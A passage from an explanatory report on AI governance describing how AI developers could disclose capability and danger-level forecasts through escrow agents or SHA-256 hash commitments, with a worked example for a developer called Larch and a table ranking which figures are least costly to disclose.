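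Where there is no suitable regulator, an escrow agent could hold the forecast. This would be a neutral party, such as a university or an audit firm, that keeps the document and releases it on an agreed date. The agent could check beforehand that the entry is complete and that its ranges aren't absurdly wide. The developer would have to trust the agent with secret information that is very valuable to competitors and, if the company's shares are publicly traded, to investors, so the agent would need good security and strict rules against trading on it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could do the same job.

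Delaying publication of a forecast protects a developer because information about its models loses value quickly. Anthropic followed Fable 5, released in June 2026, with Fable 5.1 in August, so by the end of the year a forecast of Fable 5's score would have been of little use to rivals. But a forecast published with the result gives no warning, so hospitals could not use it to decide when to replace old software. Delay is therefore acceptable for forecasts meant mainly to build a track record, but much less so for the probability that a model will be dangerous.

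### Sealing a forecast with a hash

Scientists used sealed predictions long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a Latin sentence with its letters rearranged in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed the sentence. This let him show that he had found the law first without telling his rivals what it was before then.

A hash commitment does the same job more securely. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. One widely used function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital letter, into one that begins 185f8db3. As long as the function remains sound, nobody can work back from the code to an unpredictable text or find a second text with the same code. Larch could use it as follows:

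1. The registry gives Larch's planned run the next number on the company's page, Larch-3. It publishes the benchmark, the test conditions, the judge and the scoring date.
2. Larch writes down the part it wants to hide: "Larch-3, CodeFix 2.1, 80% chance of a score between 50 and 70."
3. Larch's computer generates a random secret of 32 bytes and adds it to the text.
4. Larch puts the text and the secret through the hash function and sends the resulting code to the registry.
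5. The registry publishes the code on February 1, 2027, before training begins.
6. On the scoring date, Larch reveals the text and the secret.
7. Anyone can put them through the same function. If the result matches the published code, Larch has not altered its forecast.

In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest for AI forecasters, each entrant submits a code computed from the round number, its forecasts and a 32-byte secret. Entrants reveal their forecasts only after the submission deadline, so they can't copy each other's.

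The random secret is necessary because there are few plausible forecasts. If Larch gave its range in whole numbers from 0 to 100, there would be only 5,050 possible ranges. A rival could run all of them through the function in less than a second and see which one produced Larch's code. With the secret added, the rival would also have to guess the secret from 2^256 possibilities, a number with 78 digits.

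The entry number also prevents Larch from filing several forecasts for one model and revealing only the correct one. Without it, Larch could file five codes, one for each of the ranges 0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100. If the model scored 65, Larch would reveal only the fourth forecast. That forecast would match its code, and nobody could tell that the four unopened codes were about the same model. The registry should therefore accept only one code for each numbered run and list any code that Larch fails to open. Because the number is also part of the hidden text, Larch can't later apply the same forecast to a different run.

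Larch might refuse to open a failed forecast, or say that it had lost the secret. The registry could give any unopened yes-or-no forecast a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, so that Larch could never improve its average by keeping one closed. Cancelled runs would still need separate treatment, as they would in an open registry. The numbering also works only if Larch registers every large run, and a hash can't show whether it has.

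Unlike an escrow agent, a hash requires no trust in whoever keeps the record, but nobody can check the hidden text until Larch reveals it. The text might be incomplete or give a range too wide to be informative. Larch could avoid this by also giving a copy to the judge. A sealed forecast preserves the whole track record, but until the scoring date the public learns only that a run is planned. Sealing might also suit a company selling shares for the first time, since investors can learn nothing about the model from the hash.

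### Which forecasts cost least to disclose

Nobody has measured how much a firm would lose by disclosing each figure. The table ranks the figures by estimated loss, from smallest to largest, based on what a competitor could infer from each one and what companies have already published.

| Figure | What a competitor learns | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a published danger level | That a more capable model may be coming | Publish before training |
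| Growth in time horizon over the current model | The size of the next step | Publish a broad range |
| Score on a named benchmark | How strong the product will be, and for which customers | Publish a broad range, or seal it |
| Start and end of training | When to expect a release | Publish the quarter, and give the regulator exact dates |
| Expected loss | How good pretraining will be | Seal until the scoring date |
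| Exact computing power | Spending and, combined with loss or scores, efficiency | Publish a band, and give the judge the figure |
| Data and training methods | How to copy the model | Leave out |

The danger-level forecast comes first because it refers to a threshold that companies already publish and does not reveal how the developer will reach it. Belfield thinks companies may regard expected capability as sensitive too, and a high probability would interest competitors and investors. But competitors could not use it to improve their own models.

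The computing power used to train a model is more sensitive than the model's loss, because companies guard it more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the losses of unreleased models. But Anthropic has given only an upper limit on computing power for most of its models, and OpenAI's chart omits it. A forecast of a future model's loss reveals more than a record of past loss, so the registry should keep the forecast sealed until the model exists. The registry could also keep a developer's efficiency private by never publishing exact figures for both computing power and loss.

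Larch could follow the table by changing its entry slightly. On February 1 it would publish its 10% chance of reaching the danger level for cyberattacks, along with the judge, the test conditions and a planned computing power between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. It would seal its benchmark range with a hash and give the judge a copy of the range and the exact computing power. Defenders would have the warning before training began, but competitors would not learn the withheld details until the forecast was scored.
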